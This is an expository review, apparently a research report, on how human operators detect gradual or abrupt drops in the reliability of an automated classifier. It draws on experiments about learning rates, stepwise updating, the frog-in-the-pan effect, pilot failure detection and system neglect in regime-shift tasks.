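| 1 | Correct | 10% | 8% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | Correct | 9% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | Error | 14% | 25% | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | Correct | 13% | 20% | 17% | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | Correct | 12% | 16% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| 6 | Correct | 12% | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
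| 7 | Error | 16% | 30% | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| 8 | Error | 20% | 44% | 28% | 33% | 10% |
| 9 | Correct | 19% | 35% | 26% | 26% | 10% |
| 10 | Error | 23% | 48% | 31% | 38% | 75% |
| 11 | Error | 27% | 59% | 36% | 51% | 75% |
| 12 | Error | 31% | 67% | 40% | 62% | 75% |

Only the last column contains an event that could be called noticing. In the other columns, the estimate rises, and someone would have to decide separately how high it must go to count as a change.

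### A memory of four or five cases

Norton and colleagues compared accounts like these on their ellipse-sorting task. Eleven people, one of them an author of the study, did 800 trials in each of two versions. In one version, they pressed a key to categorize each ellipse. In the other, they rotated a line before the ellipse appeared to mark where they would divide the two categories. The best place for the line depends on how common each category is, so its movements from trial to trial reflect changes in the person's beliefs about those proportions. Participants learned the correct category after every trial and knew that the proportions might change.

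Everyone adapted to the changes, but they also kept moving the line during the long stretches when nothing had changed and an ideal observer would have settled on a position.

A delta rule with a fixed learning rate and a pull towards 50:50 described this behaviour best among the models in the main comparison. The average learning rate was about 0.2 in both versions, which amounts to a memory of four or five trials, although the proportions stayed constant for about 100 trials at a time. Because of the pull towards 50:50, someone whose recent experience suggested that 80% of ellipses belonged to one category behaved as if the figure were about 67% in the key-press version and 72% in the line version.

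The researchers also fitted a mixture of three delta rules, which did worse. A Bayesian observer with several wrong beliefs at once fitted as well as the delta rule, so they could not rule it out, but they preferred the delta rule because it was simpler.

With a memory this short, random variation would hide a fall from 95% to 90% in the vehicle classifier. Norton's participants only had to detect changes of at least 15 percentage points, in proportions that ranged from 20% to 80%. People may use a longer memory when errors are rare. Some evidence suggests that they can adjust in this way. Earlier studies that Foucault and Meyniel review found higher average learning rates when changes were frequent and lower ones when outcomes were noisier.

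### Learning rates after a change point

Norton and colleagues estimated a single learning rate for each person from hundreds of trials, which could hide a rate that rose and fell. Foucault and Meyniel measured the rate after every observation, without needing a model of the participant's thinking. If a participant's estimate moves from 30% to 37% when a blue circle appears, the prediction error is 70 points and the shift is 7, so the learning rate for that observation is 7/70, or 0.1.

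Ninety-six people recruited online did two tasks. In one, a hidden person threw snowballs, and participants tracked the thrower's position from where the snowballs landed. In the other, a hidden wheel produced blue or yellow circles, and participants tracked the proportion of blue. Observations came every 1.5 seconds in sequences of 75, and participants responded with a slider that followed their hand movements without clicking. The instructions said that the thrower might move and someone might replace the wheel, but participants got no notice when this happened. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

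In the snowball task, the learning rate rose to nearly 1 at the first observation after a change and then dropped back. The snowballs normally landed close together, so one that landed far away showed that the thrower had moved. In the wheel task, a single blue circle gave much less evidence of a change, and the learning rate rose more gently. It was still above its earlier level at the eighth observation after the change. A fixed learning rate cannot produce either pattern. Averaged over participants, both patterns closely matched those of an ideal observer.

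The learning rate also rose for different reasons in the two tasks, as the theory predicts. In the snowball task, the probability of a change given the latest observation influenced the learning rate about three times as much as prior uncertainty did. In the wheel task, prior uncertainty had about twice as much influence as that probability. An operator who sees only right and wrong labels is in the same position as someone doing the wheel task, and has to let uncertainty build up over several observations.

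People match the ideal observer mainly on average. Foucault and Meyniel gave the same sequences to several people, which let them separate the errors that participants shared from those that varied between them. In the wheel task, shared errors made up 17% of the total deviation from the ideal estimates, and varying errors made up the other 83%. Averaging over many people removes most of the varying errors, but an operator usually works alone. Random noise in learning does not explain why people's learning rates changed, however, because simulated learners with a fixed rate and added noise did not reproduce those changes.

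The experiment also left out small changes. The wheel's proportion of blue always lay between 10% and 90%, and each change had to multiply or divide the odds by at least four. A fall in reliability from 95% to 90% multiplies the odds of an error by only 2.1, from 1:19 to 1:9. The researchers excluded such changes because even the ideal observer's learning rate hardly responded to them. Changes were also frequent. Once six observations had passed since the last change, the probability of another was 1 in 20 at each observation. So the results show that people can adjust their learning skilfully to large, frequent changes they have been told to expect.

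### Do people update in steps or on every trial?

Participants in Gallistel's ring experiment moved their sliders only once every 18.1 draws on average, and just 7% of the moves came one draw after the previous move, according to Foucault and Meyniel. If people adjust their estimates after every observation, these long pauses need explaining. Robinson's participants had also produced this stepwise pattern, as did those in two later studies from 2017. One of those studies used a smoothly changing probability, so the steps also occur when the probability drifts.

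Gallistel and colleagues took the staircase as evidence that people's beliefs themselves change in steps. They rejected a simpler explanation, in which the private estimate changes after every draw but the person moves the slider only when the gap between the two exceeds a fixed threshold. If that were true, all moves would be fairly large, but people made small moves as well as large ones, sometimes after long waits.

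Critics objected that the slider made changing an estimate more work than keeping it. Participants could keep an estimate by clicking "Next", where the mouse pointer already was, but to change it they had to move the pointer to the slider, drag it, and come back. Anderson (2024), in *Is Intermittent Updating of Probability Estimates Due to Motor Costs?*, points out that participants might reasonably accept a little imprecision to save effort, especially students who want to finish and collect course credit.

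Foucault and Meyniel rebuilt Gallistel's interface and estimated that each slider adjustment took 4 to 5 seconds. Adjusting the slider after each of the 1,000 draws would have taken 67 to 83 minutes, but the average session lasted 25.6 minutes. In Foucault and Meyniel's own task, where the slider followed the hand and observations came at a fixed pace, people updated every 1.4 observations, and 84% of updates came after a single observation. This is strong evidence that people can revise an estimate almost continuously. It doesn't establish what Gallistel's participants were doing, because the two experiments also differed in pace and in how often the probability changed.

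In 2023, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg published a reanalysis of the earlier data, which they describe in *Further perceptions of probability* (2024). They compared Gallistel's model with one in which a private estimate changes after every draw, while a separate process accumulates evidence until it is worth moving the slider. The second model, which differs from the fixed threshold that Gallistel and colleagues had rejected, explained the data better. This weakens the case for stepwise beliefs, since people can move the slider in steps even if their estimate changes smoothly.

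In their 2024 paper, the same researchers tested whether the staircase was as universal as earlier studies had claimed. They first copied the ring task as closely as they could, with 30 participants and 2,000 draws each. The proportion of blue rings rose and fell in a smooth wave. On average, participants held the slider still for long periods, but some individuals showed no staircase. Estimates were also much less accurate than in the original study. They were off by an average of 25 percentage points when the wave was slow and 33 when it was fast, compared with about 16 in the original.

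On rereading the earlier papers, the researchers noticed that all the earlier participants, unlike their own, had known that the probability would change. So they ran a second experiment with 60 people, using the slow wave. They told some participants in advance that the contents of the box might change after each draw. For some, they attached the slider to the mouse, so that moving it took hardly any effort. Payment now depended on accuracy for most participants.

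| Information and effort | Average draws between slider moves | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of changes, easy slider | 7.9 | 28 points |
| Not told of changes, awkward slider | 39.6 | 31 points |
| Told of changes, easy slider | 5.0 | 26 points |
| Told of changes, awkward slider | 10.1 | 16 points |

Only people who both knew about the changes and had the awkward slider reproduced the earlier combination of good accuracy and long pauses. The average pause of 39.6 draws is less reliable than the other averages, because two people raised it with pauses of well over 100 draws. Even so, knowing about the changes and having the awkward slider each clearly affected how often people moved the slider.

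An awkward slider makes informed people more accurate, which is odd. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that participants read intentions into the design. If a slider is awkward to move, participants may assume that the experimenter doesn't expect them to move it often, so the box must be changing slowly and they should average over more draws. The researchers did not test this possible explanation. If they are right, people base their assumptions about how often the probability changes partly on the tools they are given.

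Neither of the original positions is entirely correct. People can track a probability from one outcome to the next, and their beliefs about how the world changes affect how they track it. Forsgren and colleagues argue that a complete theory also needs a third process for deciding when a private estimate is worth reporting.

### Why the dispute matters for noticing

If people keep an estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then adapting to a change and noticing it are almost the same event. When the operator abandons "one error in twenty" because it no longer fits, he or she has both a new estimate and a rough date for the change. But the operator may also go for a long time without sensing that anything is wrong, because evidence below the threshold doesn't change the estimate.

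If people follow a delta rule, an operator's estimate can rise gradually from 5% to 10% without the operator sensing a change at any point. To notice the change, the operator has to compare the present estimate with a remembered earlier one. The rule doesn't keep earlier estimates, because each update overwrites the last. It also doesn't provide a degree of confidence. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* explains that delta-rule models produce a single number, not a set of probabilities.

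A rise in a person's learning rate after a change doesn't prove that they detected it, because a system can adjust its learning rate without representing changes at all. In earlier work, Foucault and Meyniel trained a small artificial neural network on the wheel task without building in any knowledge of how the wheel changed. A network with three recurrent units, which carry information forward from one observation to the next, learned to adapt almost as well as the ideal observer. The 96 human participants may have known when the wheel had changed, but their slider movements can't show whether they did, and nobody asked them to report it.

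The "I take that back" button provides better evidence. To withdraw a report, people have to reinterpret outcomes from before and after the supposed change, which they couldn't do if they remembered only their current estimate. So the people in the ring experiment seem to have kept some record of the past in addition to a running average. They also had two buttons in front of them for all 10,000 draws to remind them to look for changes, and most operators have no such reminder. Confidence ratings may also show how people detect changes. Norton and colleagues mention a study by Heilbron and Meyniel in which these ratings helped to distinguish people who track change points from people who only average recent outcomes, even when the two groups made similar predictions.

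If a few seconds of mouse movement can keep people from reporting a revised estimate in the laboratory, the effort of filling in a fault report or challenging a supplier could keep an operator from voicing doubts for much longer. An operator who says nothing may already trust the classifier less. A supervisor could check by asking for a quick estimate of the error rate at the end of every shift and recording the answers, so that nobody has to remember last month's estimate.

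## Is gradual change harder to notice than abrupt change?

A record of past estimates would help most with noticing drift, where each day looks like the one before. People often assume that slow change escapes notice, and illustrate this with the story of a frog that stays in a pan while the water slowly comes to the boil. Finance researchers named the "frog-in-the-pan" phenomenon after this story. In it, investors react less to news that arrives in many small pieces than to news that arrives in a few large ones.

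Experiments only partly support the assumption that gradual change is harder to notice. People tend to respond later to gradual changes, but a gradual change also provides weaker evidence at first, so an ideal observer would respond later too. Some people follow smooth changes well. An abrupt fault with no immediate visible effect can even be harder to notice than a slow one.

### Small errors and slow learning

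In *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked 109 students to predict the next number on a scale from 0 to 50. The numbers varied around an average that moved during the task. In one block of 100 trials, the average jumped by 10 at a time, for example from 25 to 35. In the other block, the average moved the same distance in two steps of 5, ten trials apart, and the researchers chose the individual numbers to avoid sudden leaps.

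The average learning rate was 0.53 while the numbers were moving gradually, the same as when they were only fluctuating at random. At an abrupt change it was 0.69. Prediction errors averaged 2.6 in the gradual trials and 10.5 in the abrupt ones. Learning sped up sharply once an error exceeded about 5.3.

The researchers attribute the difference to surprise, arguing that only a large gap between expectation and outcome makes people doubt what they believed. To measure surprise, they added a second task. After each prediction, a letter appeared on a rectangle whose width showed the size of the participant's latest error, and the participant had to press the matching mouse button as fast as possible. Responses took 1.1 seconds on average after an abrupt change and 0.85 seconds in the gradual trials, which suggests that the unusually wide rectangle caught people's attention. The slower responses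 don't prove that surprise caused the faster learning, because a large error could have caused each separately. Even with surprise, a minority of participants kept to their old strategy at the first abrupt change, perhaps because they could not yet tell whether the change meant anything.

A more basic problem is that the experiment varied size along with speed. Each stage of a gradual change was half as large as an abrupt change, so people may have learned more slowly because the steps were small rather than because the change was slow. A third block with isolated jumps of 5 could have distinguished between the two explanations.

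A low learning rate after a small error can also be correct. The numbers had a standard deviation of 1.7, so a participant who knew the current average exactly would still miss by 2.6 or more about one time in eight, but would miss by 10.5 or more less than once in a billion trials. An error of 2.6 is therefore weak evidence that the average has moved, while an error of 10.5 is close to proof, so an ideal observer would also learn faster from the larger error.

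The participants did not fall far behind the gradual changes either. Their predictions missed by an average of 2.6, compared with about 1.4 for someone who always knew the true average. They shifted their next prediction by an average of 2.4 in the gradual trials and 9.8 in the abrupt ones, or about 94% and 93% of the average error. These figures ignore the direction of each shift, so they include some aimless movement and overstate how much people learned from small errors. Even so, they suggest that people kept adjusting their predictions during gradual change. The study shows that people give more weight to large errors than to small ones, but it does not show that they miss gradual change.

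### Reaching the same place by two routes

A fairer comparison takes people to the same end point either quickly or slowly. According to Liang, Liu and colleagues, Offerman and colleagues did something like this with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot. A subsidy for contributing rose either quickly or gradually, and contributions increased about four times as much after the quick rise. Giving players a second task made little difference, so Offerman and colleagues rejected inattention as the explanation. They proposed that players keep to their earlier decision while the situation looks roughly constant, because reconsidering it takes effort.

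However, the players could see the subsidy directly, whereas an operator must infer an error rate from a noisy record. The result suggests that people are slow to *reconsider* after gradual change, even when they can see it happening.

In an investment experiment, Yang found a smaller effect. People made similar decisions whether the information came as a series of small changes or one large change, but they took longer to decide after the small ones.

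*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seems to offer the comparison most directly relevant to oversight. In the first of its four studies, 76 people approved or rejected estimates of how much money was in a pictured jar, which always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, after which the estimates jumped to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Both groups saw identical estimates from round 11 onwards.

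Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept the inflated estimates after a gradual rise. One reason they gave was that people compare each new action with recent ones, so if the last estimate seemed acceptable, a slightly higher one will too. They also argued that participants partly failed to notice the inflation.

Approval was an imperfect measure of whether approvers noticed the inflation. They earned 4% of each estimate they accepted, or 56 cents for an estimate of $14. The computer checked one estimate in ten and deducted $5 if the approver had accepted a figure more than 10% from the true value. Knowingly accepting a false $14 estimate therefore paid slightly more on average than rejecting it, so some approvers may have noticed the inflation and accepted it anyway.

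More importantly, a direct replication of a representative study from the paper did not confirm the original result. Max Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one failed replication of the paper, which may be the same attempt.

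Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies any misconduct. The report does not name the 2009 paper, but the failed replication is reason enough not to rely on that paper. One failed replication does not establish that gradual inflation is as easy to notice as a sudden jump, but it removes what looked like the most relevant evidence that gradual inflation is harder to notice. The paper had been influential, and Liang, Liu and colleagues describe the stock-market research as building on it, although that research has its own data.

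### When the odds slide

Another group of experiments measured how people's choices respond when the odds change slowly. Cheyette, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Choice adaptation to increasing and decreasing event probabilities*, had 240 people choose 100 times between a guaranteed 250 points and a gamble that paid either 500 points or nothing. For one group, the chance of winning the gamble rose by one percentage point per trial, from 1% to 100%. For another, it fell from 100% to 1%, and for the rest it stayed at 50%. Participants weren't told about the changes and saw only the result of the option they chose.

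In both changing groups, the better option switched at trial 50. When the odds were falling, the share of people choosing the gamble dropped to half at that trial. When the odds were rising, the share did not reach half until trial 98. Over the second half of the task, people chose the better option 64% of the time when the odds were falling and 33% of the time when they were rising.

Part of this difference arose because people who had given up on the gamble could not see it improve. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* repeated the task with 525 people and showed some of them the result of the option they had not chosen. These people chose the better option in the second half 64% of the time when the odds fell and 52% when they rose, a gap of 12 percentage points. Without the extra information, the figures were 67% and 44%, a gap of 23 points.

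Slow learning cannot explain it either. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 would lag about five trials behind odds that move by one point per trial, in either direction. A delay of 48 trials in one direction and none in the other must have another cause. One possible cause is a dislike of risk. In Cheyette's group with constant odds, people chose the gamble only 36% of the time, although it was worth exactly as much on average as the certain 250 points. Another is a reluctance to revise a first impression, called "stickiness" in the larger study.

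These experiments show that people can go a long time without taking advantage of a gradual change. Neither study included an abrupt change, so we can't tell whether one would have been easier to notice. How the results apply to a classifier also depends on whether it is getting better or worse. A good classifier that slowly gets worse resembles the falling odds, to which people responded faster. The slow response would be more likely from an operator who had learned to ignore a poor classifier and kept doing so after it improved.

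### People who followed a smooth change

*Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants predicted an outcome from several cues that were not fully reliable, while the relationship between cues and outcome changed abruptly or gradually. Participants responded to both kinds of change, and the researchers found no evidence that they adapted to the two in qualitatively different ways. Participants also showed good insight into what they had learned. This is evidence against a special blindness to gradual change, although people could learn in the same way from both kinds of change and still take longer with one of them.

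Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, adapted the ring experiment so that the proportion of green rings changed smoothly. Nine people made 10,000 draws each. For four, the proportion followed a regular wave, from 0% to 100% and back every 200 draws. For the other five, it stayed constant for irregular stretches, with smooth changes in between. Participants were told that the proportion would change without announcement, but not whether the changes would be sudden, gradual or regular.

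The researchers looked for points where the proportion reversed direction, started moving or stopped moving, and counted each as detected when the participant next moved the slider in the new direction. By this measure, people detected 92% of the changes, and the median participant typically took 29 draws to detect one. The measure is generous because someone who keeps moving the slider up and down will eventually move it the right way by luck.

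The participants' remarks afterwards are more convincing. All four who had experienced the wave said, without prompting, that the probability had changed periodically. To describe a wave, a person has to remember that the proportion used to be higher or lower, so these participants had noticed the drift as well as followed it. They were less consistent at noticing that it had stopped. In the last session, when the proportion stayed at 50%, two of the four kept their estimates largely steady, but the other two continued to vary theirs widely.

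Their success may have depended on the warning in the instructions, because people in Forsgren and colleagues' first experiment had no such warning and followed a smooth wave poorly.

These changes were also fast compared with the drift that an operator might face. The wave and the odds in the gambling task both moved by an average of one percentage point per draw. A classifier whose error rate rises from 5% to 10% over 1,000 pictures changes 200 times more slowly. The experiments suggest that people can notice a smooth change if it is large and quick enough, but they don't establish how slow it can be before people miss it.

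### When the sudden fault is the hidden one

Pilots supervising an autopilot have a more realistic task, and researchers have timed their responses to both slow and fast failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes a simulator experiment in which Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 hours of flying experience.

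| Failure | Fastest response | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |
| Autopilot slowly changes the pitch (0.2 degrees per second) | 0.33 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Nose runs away downwards | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Aircraft rolls rapidly (12 to 15 degrees per second) | 1.09 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

The slower and less obvious failures generally took much longer to catch. Beringer found a similar but weaker pattern in an earlier experiment with 29 pilots. They took between 21 and 85 seconds to respond to a slow change in pitch, and between 12 and 54 seconds to respond to a commanded roll of 6 degrees per second.

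A pilot's delay can be measured by how far the aircraft moves before the pilot responds, as well as by time. If the aircraft kept moving at the stated speeds, the slowest response to the slow pitch failure came after about 15 degrees of movement, while the slowest response to the rapid roll came after about 60 degrees or more, even though the slow failure went on for longer. Some of that extra time was therefore the time the failure needed to become visible. This does not make the slow failure the easier one, because pitch and roll are not equally dangerous at the same angle and nobody can react instantly to a rapid roll. In another simulator study, two pilots found errors in their instruments sooner when the errors were larger.

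The longest delay in the table, up to 263 seconds, may be due as much to which instrument failed as to how slowly it failed. The attitude indicator is the pilot's main means of telling whether the aircraft is level, so when it drifts, a pilot who trusts it will tilt the aircraft to match. The pilot can find the fault only by comparing the indicator with other instruments or the view outside.

Contrary to the usual finding, pilots in an older experiment noticed a gradual failure more readily than an abrupt one. Vreuls and colleagues (1968) made autopilots fail during simulated final approaches. In some failures the autopilot steered the aircraft off course at a quarter of a degree per second, and in others it stopped controlling the aircraft and caused no movement itself. Pilots missed the slow drift in 5 of 216 cases (about 2%) and the stopped autopilot in 39 of 216 (18%). Without a caution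 light, they took an average of 7 seconds to detect the drift and 16 seconds to detect the stopped autopilot.

The autopilot failed all at once, but the pilot could see nothing wrong until wind or some other disturbance pushed the aircraft off its path. How easily people notice a fault depends on how quickly its signs appear, which can differ from how quickly the fault develops.

A classifier that falls overnight from 95% to 90% reliability is more like the dead autopilot than the rapid roll. The cause is sudden, but the signs accumulate over a hundred pictures or more. The comparison is limited, because pilots read continuous instruments and can sometimes identify a failure at a glance, while no one can identify a drop in reliability from a single wrong label.

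### Why drift might escape notice

The simplest explanation for why gradual change is harder to notice is that each case provides less evidence of it, which would slow any observer. By the first-order rule, an ideal observer needs about three times as many cases to detect an error rate drifting from 5% to 10% over 1,000 cases as to detect an abrupt step of the same size. A longer delay in people would suggest a human weakness with gradual change only if it exceeded that ratio. None of these experiments compared people's delays for matched steps and drifts with the ideal observer's, so they can't establish that such a weakness exists.

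The surprise explanation works best when a single observation can reveal the change. A number that lands 10 away from where it was expected is startling, but a single wrong label is not, and it looks the same whether reliability fell abruptly, is drifting, or has not changed. Surprise therefore gives little reason to expect a large difference between noticing an abrupt fall from 95% to 90% and noticing a gradual one. Surprise would matter more if reliability fell to 50%, because an abrupt fall would soon produce a startling run of errors, while a gradual one would give the operator time to get used to each error rate before the next.

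Piccoli and colleagues, who studied extreme events in the stock market, argued that investors focus on how extreme a piece of evidence is and pay too little attention to how much evidence there is. If operators do the same, they would find drift harder to notice, because it produces a lot of mild evidence and little extreme evidence.

The remaining explanation is that a person may compare the system only with how it was recently. The standard of comparison then moves along with the change, so the difference never becomes large. The table shows this effect for an operator who counts errors in blocks of 200 pictures while the error rate rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 1,000 pictures.

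| Block of 200 pictures | Expected errors | Change from the previous block | Excess over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 11 | +1 | +1 |
| Second | 13 | +2 | +3 |
| Third | 15 | +2 | +5 |
| Fourth | 17 | +2 | +7 |
| Fifth | 19 | +2 | +9 |
| After the drift | 20 | +1 | +10 |

Two blocks from an unchanged classifier will often differ by four or five errors by chance. If the classifier changes gradually, an operator who compares each block with the one before would be looking for a difference of one or two errors, which is too small to pick out. An operator who remembers that the classifier used to make about 10 errors per block has a much better chance of noticing the change, because at that rate fewer than 1 in 100 blocks would have 19 or more errors.

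A step change, by contrast, gives even the forgetful operator one opportunity to notice it. The count rises from about 10 to about 20 between two neighbouring blocks, roughly twice the difference that chance usually produces. If the operator misses that rise, the next comparison is between 20 and 20 and shows no change. So a moving standard makes drift harder to notice than a step, by more than the difference in evidence justifies.

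The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that people compare in this way. Gino and Bazerman's result was the most direct evidence that they do. Learning by the delta rule would also produce a moving standard automatically. But people sometimes remember the earlier level, as did the four participants who described the wave in Ricci and Gallistel's experiment. That task may have made remembering easier, because the proportion repeatedly returned to its extremes. A classifier that slowly declines may never return to its old level, so people would not have the same reminder.

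### Following a change without being able to report it

A moving standard can make change harder to notice even while a person's estimates stay accurate. Suppose an operator learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.01. During the drift over 1,000 pictures, the operator's expected error rate would trail the true rate by about half a percentage point on average. At the end, the operator would expect about 9.5% errors when the true rate was 10%. The estimate would be less accurate just after a step of the same size, when it would be five points out.

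But the small gap also means that the outcomes still look normal. In the larger gambling study, computer models that gave more weight to recent outcomes described the people who adapted well, whether the odds were rising or falling. Relying on recent outcomes helps people act on the present odds, but it may also make change harder to notice, because it discards the older outcomes that would show how far the odds have moved.

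The colour-memory experiment by de Jong and colleagues showed that people can adapt to a change without being able to report it. The reaching experiment by Werner and colleagues is some of the better evidence that abruptness specifically helps people become aware of a change, though apparently only when the change is large.

In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, the odds moved across almost the entire range from impossible to certain, yet some participants were classified as unaware of the change, based on a final questionnaire that asked directly whether one option had been better at one point in the game and worse at another. Awareness was most strongly associated with better choices when the odds were rising, which was also when people were slowest to switch. Unaware participants tended to stay with the option that had served them well at the start.

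Researchers who want to measure awareness need to ask about the present and the past separately. At the end of a long drift, an operator might correctly say that the classifier gets about one picture in ten wrong, but wrongly add that it always has.

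## Why do people miss real changes and report changes that did not happen?

An operator misses a real change when they believe that a declining classifier has always been this bad. Another operator may see a few errors close together and report that a classifier has got worse when it has not changed. A single habit could produce both mistakes, even though the first operator seems too slow to react and the second too quick.

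Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, use the term system neglect for people's tendency to react mainly to the signals in front of them, such as a run of errors, and too little to the system that produces those signals, including how noisy the signals are and how often the system changes. An ideal observer reacts strongly to a sign of change when signals are precise and changes are common, but hardly at all when signals are noisy and changes are rare. Someone who reacts about equally in both settings will underreact in the first, missing changes or reporting them late, and overreact in the second, reporting changes that did not happen.

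The idea grew out of work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who separated how striking a piece of evidence looks from how much it should count. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Four heads in five tosses favour 70% by about 13 to 1, while thirty-two heads in sixty tosses favour it by about 30 to 1. The ratio depends only on how many more heads than tails there are, which is three in the first case and four in the second. Yet people find four heads in five tosses more convincing.

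### Two blue balls

In Massey and Wu's first experiment, forty people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 series of ten coloured balls. The computer began each series by drawing from a mostly red urn, but before every draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch to a mostly blue urn and stay there. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. The urns were split 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10, and the chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, which made twelve different systems. Both numbers stayed on the screen, so participants had all the information needed to calculate the correct probability.

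The ideal calculation keeps track of the odds that the switch has happened. Let *q* be the change frequency and *d* the ratio of the two colours in an urn, which is 9 for a 90:10 urn. After a blue ball,

new odds = *d* × (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*).

After a red ball, the observer divides by *d* instead of multiplying. Suppose the urns are 90:10, the change frequency is 10%, and the first two balls are blue. The odds go from 0 to 1 and then to 11, which is a probability of 92%. With 60:40 urns and a change frequency of 1%, the same two balls raise the probability to only 4%.

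Typical answers are much closer together. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and worked out which numbers their answers implied. On average, participants treated a stated change frequency of 1% as if it were 3.7%, and a stated 10% as if it were 6.5%. A blue ball should have multiplied the odds by 1.5 with the 60:40 urns and by 9 with the 90:10 urns, but participants behaved as if the figures were about 2 and 3.5. Putting those averages into the formula reconstructs a typical participant's answers.

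| Probability of a switch | 60:40 urns, 1% change frequency | 90:10 urns, 10% change frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, one blue ball | 1.5% | 50% |
| Typical participant, one blue ball | 7% | 20% |
| Ideal observer, two blue balls | 4% | 92% |
| Typical participant, two blue balls | 19% | 54% |

The two distortions seem to be separate. How strongly a person distorted the change frequency was not significantly related to how strongly they distorted the value of a ball.

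In Massey and Wu's results, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems. In the most precise and least stable system, the median participant raised the probability by 11.6 percentage points after a blue ball, when the ideal rise was 23.1. In the noisiest and most stable system, the median rise was 2.2 points and the ideal was 5.6. These results don't contradict the theory of system neglect, which predicts only where people will overreact *more*, but the theory alone can't predict which mistake will be more common.

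The kind of answer people have to give also matters. In Massey and Wu's third experiment, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball, for 9 cents per correct prediction. A first prediction of "blue" is a yes-or-no judgement that the urn has changed, so it is closer to an operator's report than a percentage is. An ideal observer would predict blue once the chance of a switch passed 50%. In the noisiest and most stable system, students first predicted blue when the chance averaged 11%, which is roughly the chance after two blue balls at the start of a series, while an ideal observer would have waited for seven in a row. In the most precise and least stable system, students waited until the chance was 90%.

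Both figures may overstate the students' errors. With such precise signals, a single blue ball raises the probability from well below 50% to between 75% and 78%, so even an ideal observer would first predict blue there, not at 50%. And a student who occasionally guessed blue on a whim would lower the 11% figure. Overall, the students changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal observer would have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state percentages start from their last answer and adjust it too little, while a choice between two colours leaves no room for small adjustments.

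### Other explanations for the same pattern

Ordinary carelessness could look like system neglect. If the right answer is 95%, a careless answer is more likely to be too low than too high, which would resemble underreaction. To test this, Massey and Wu gave 32 students series for which the right answer was nearly the same in every system. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones meant a 41% chance of a switch in a noisy, stable system, and red, red, blue, red, blue, red meant the same chance in a precise, unstable one. Carelessness should have affected both kinds of system alike, but students gave higher probabilities in the noisy, stable systems, where the series looked more striking. Of the 32 students, 29 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

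A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper proposed several other explanations. Participants might pull each stated number towards the average of those they had seen in the experiment, shade their answers towards 50%, or disregard the numbers because percentages are hard to reason with. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with most of these concerns. That is true of shading, since the students who predicted colours gave no percentages. It is less true of a pull towards the average, which would distort the system's numbers before participants worked out an answer, and so would also affect the matched series.

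In one experiment, each person saw only one system, so they had no others to average it with. The pattern still appeared, which is better evidence against the averaging explanation. People may still pull unfamiliar numbers towards values they know from everyday life, and no version of the urn task rules out a general difficulty with percentages.

### Does practice help?

*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) tested the effect of practice. It assigned 240 students to the same twelve systems, 20 to each, and every student stayed in one system for 20 series of ten balls. After each series, the computer showed whether the urn had changed and, if so, when.

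Students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for an ideal observer. Their earnings rose during the session, but the gap with the ideal observer did not reliably shrink. It narrowed for 131 of the 240 students, or 55%, which is about what chance would produce. A less noisy measure, the distance between students' answers and the ideal ones, showed modest improvement. System neglect was strongest in the first four series but persisted to the end. In the last four, 40 of 48 comparisons between systems still went in the predicted direction. A 2013 draft of the study, *Learning to Detect Change*, gave a more optimistic account, reporting that average performance improved with experience.

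Most of the learning took place with the 90:10 urns. To explain why, Li and colleagues described people's answers with a simple rule that adds a fixed number of points after a blue ball and subtracts a fixed number after a red one. The rule comes close to the ideal answers if the numbers suit the system. A person should add about 5 points for a blue ball in the noisiest and most stable system, and about 58 in the most precise and least stable one. Someone who adds 25 in both will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

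People can learn the right numbers only if what they learn from one series holds for the next. With 90:10 urns and a 2% change frequency, the researchers took the rule that would have earned the most on one series and applied it to the others, where it earned between 48 and 80 cents. With 75:25 urns and a 10% change frequency, the best rule for one series produced results on the others ranging from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents. Students improved more in systems where what they learned was consistent across series.

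Learning to judge change is much harder for an operator than it was for the students, who found out after every ten balls whether a change had really happened. An operator who reports that the classifier has got worse may never find out whether it had, and one who misses a change may never learn that it happened.

### When nobody states the noise level

The urn experiments told participants how noisy the system was and how often it changed, and participants underused this information. Operators usually have to estimate both from the same record in which they are looking for a change. Noise and change both make outcomes more variable, so people can easily mistake one for the other, even though they should learn faster when the system is changing and more slowly when it is noisy.

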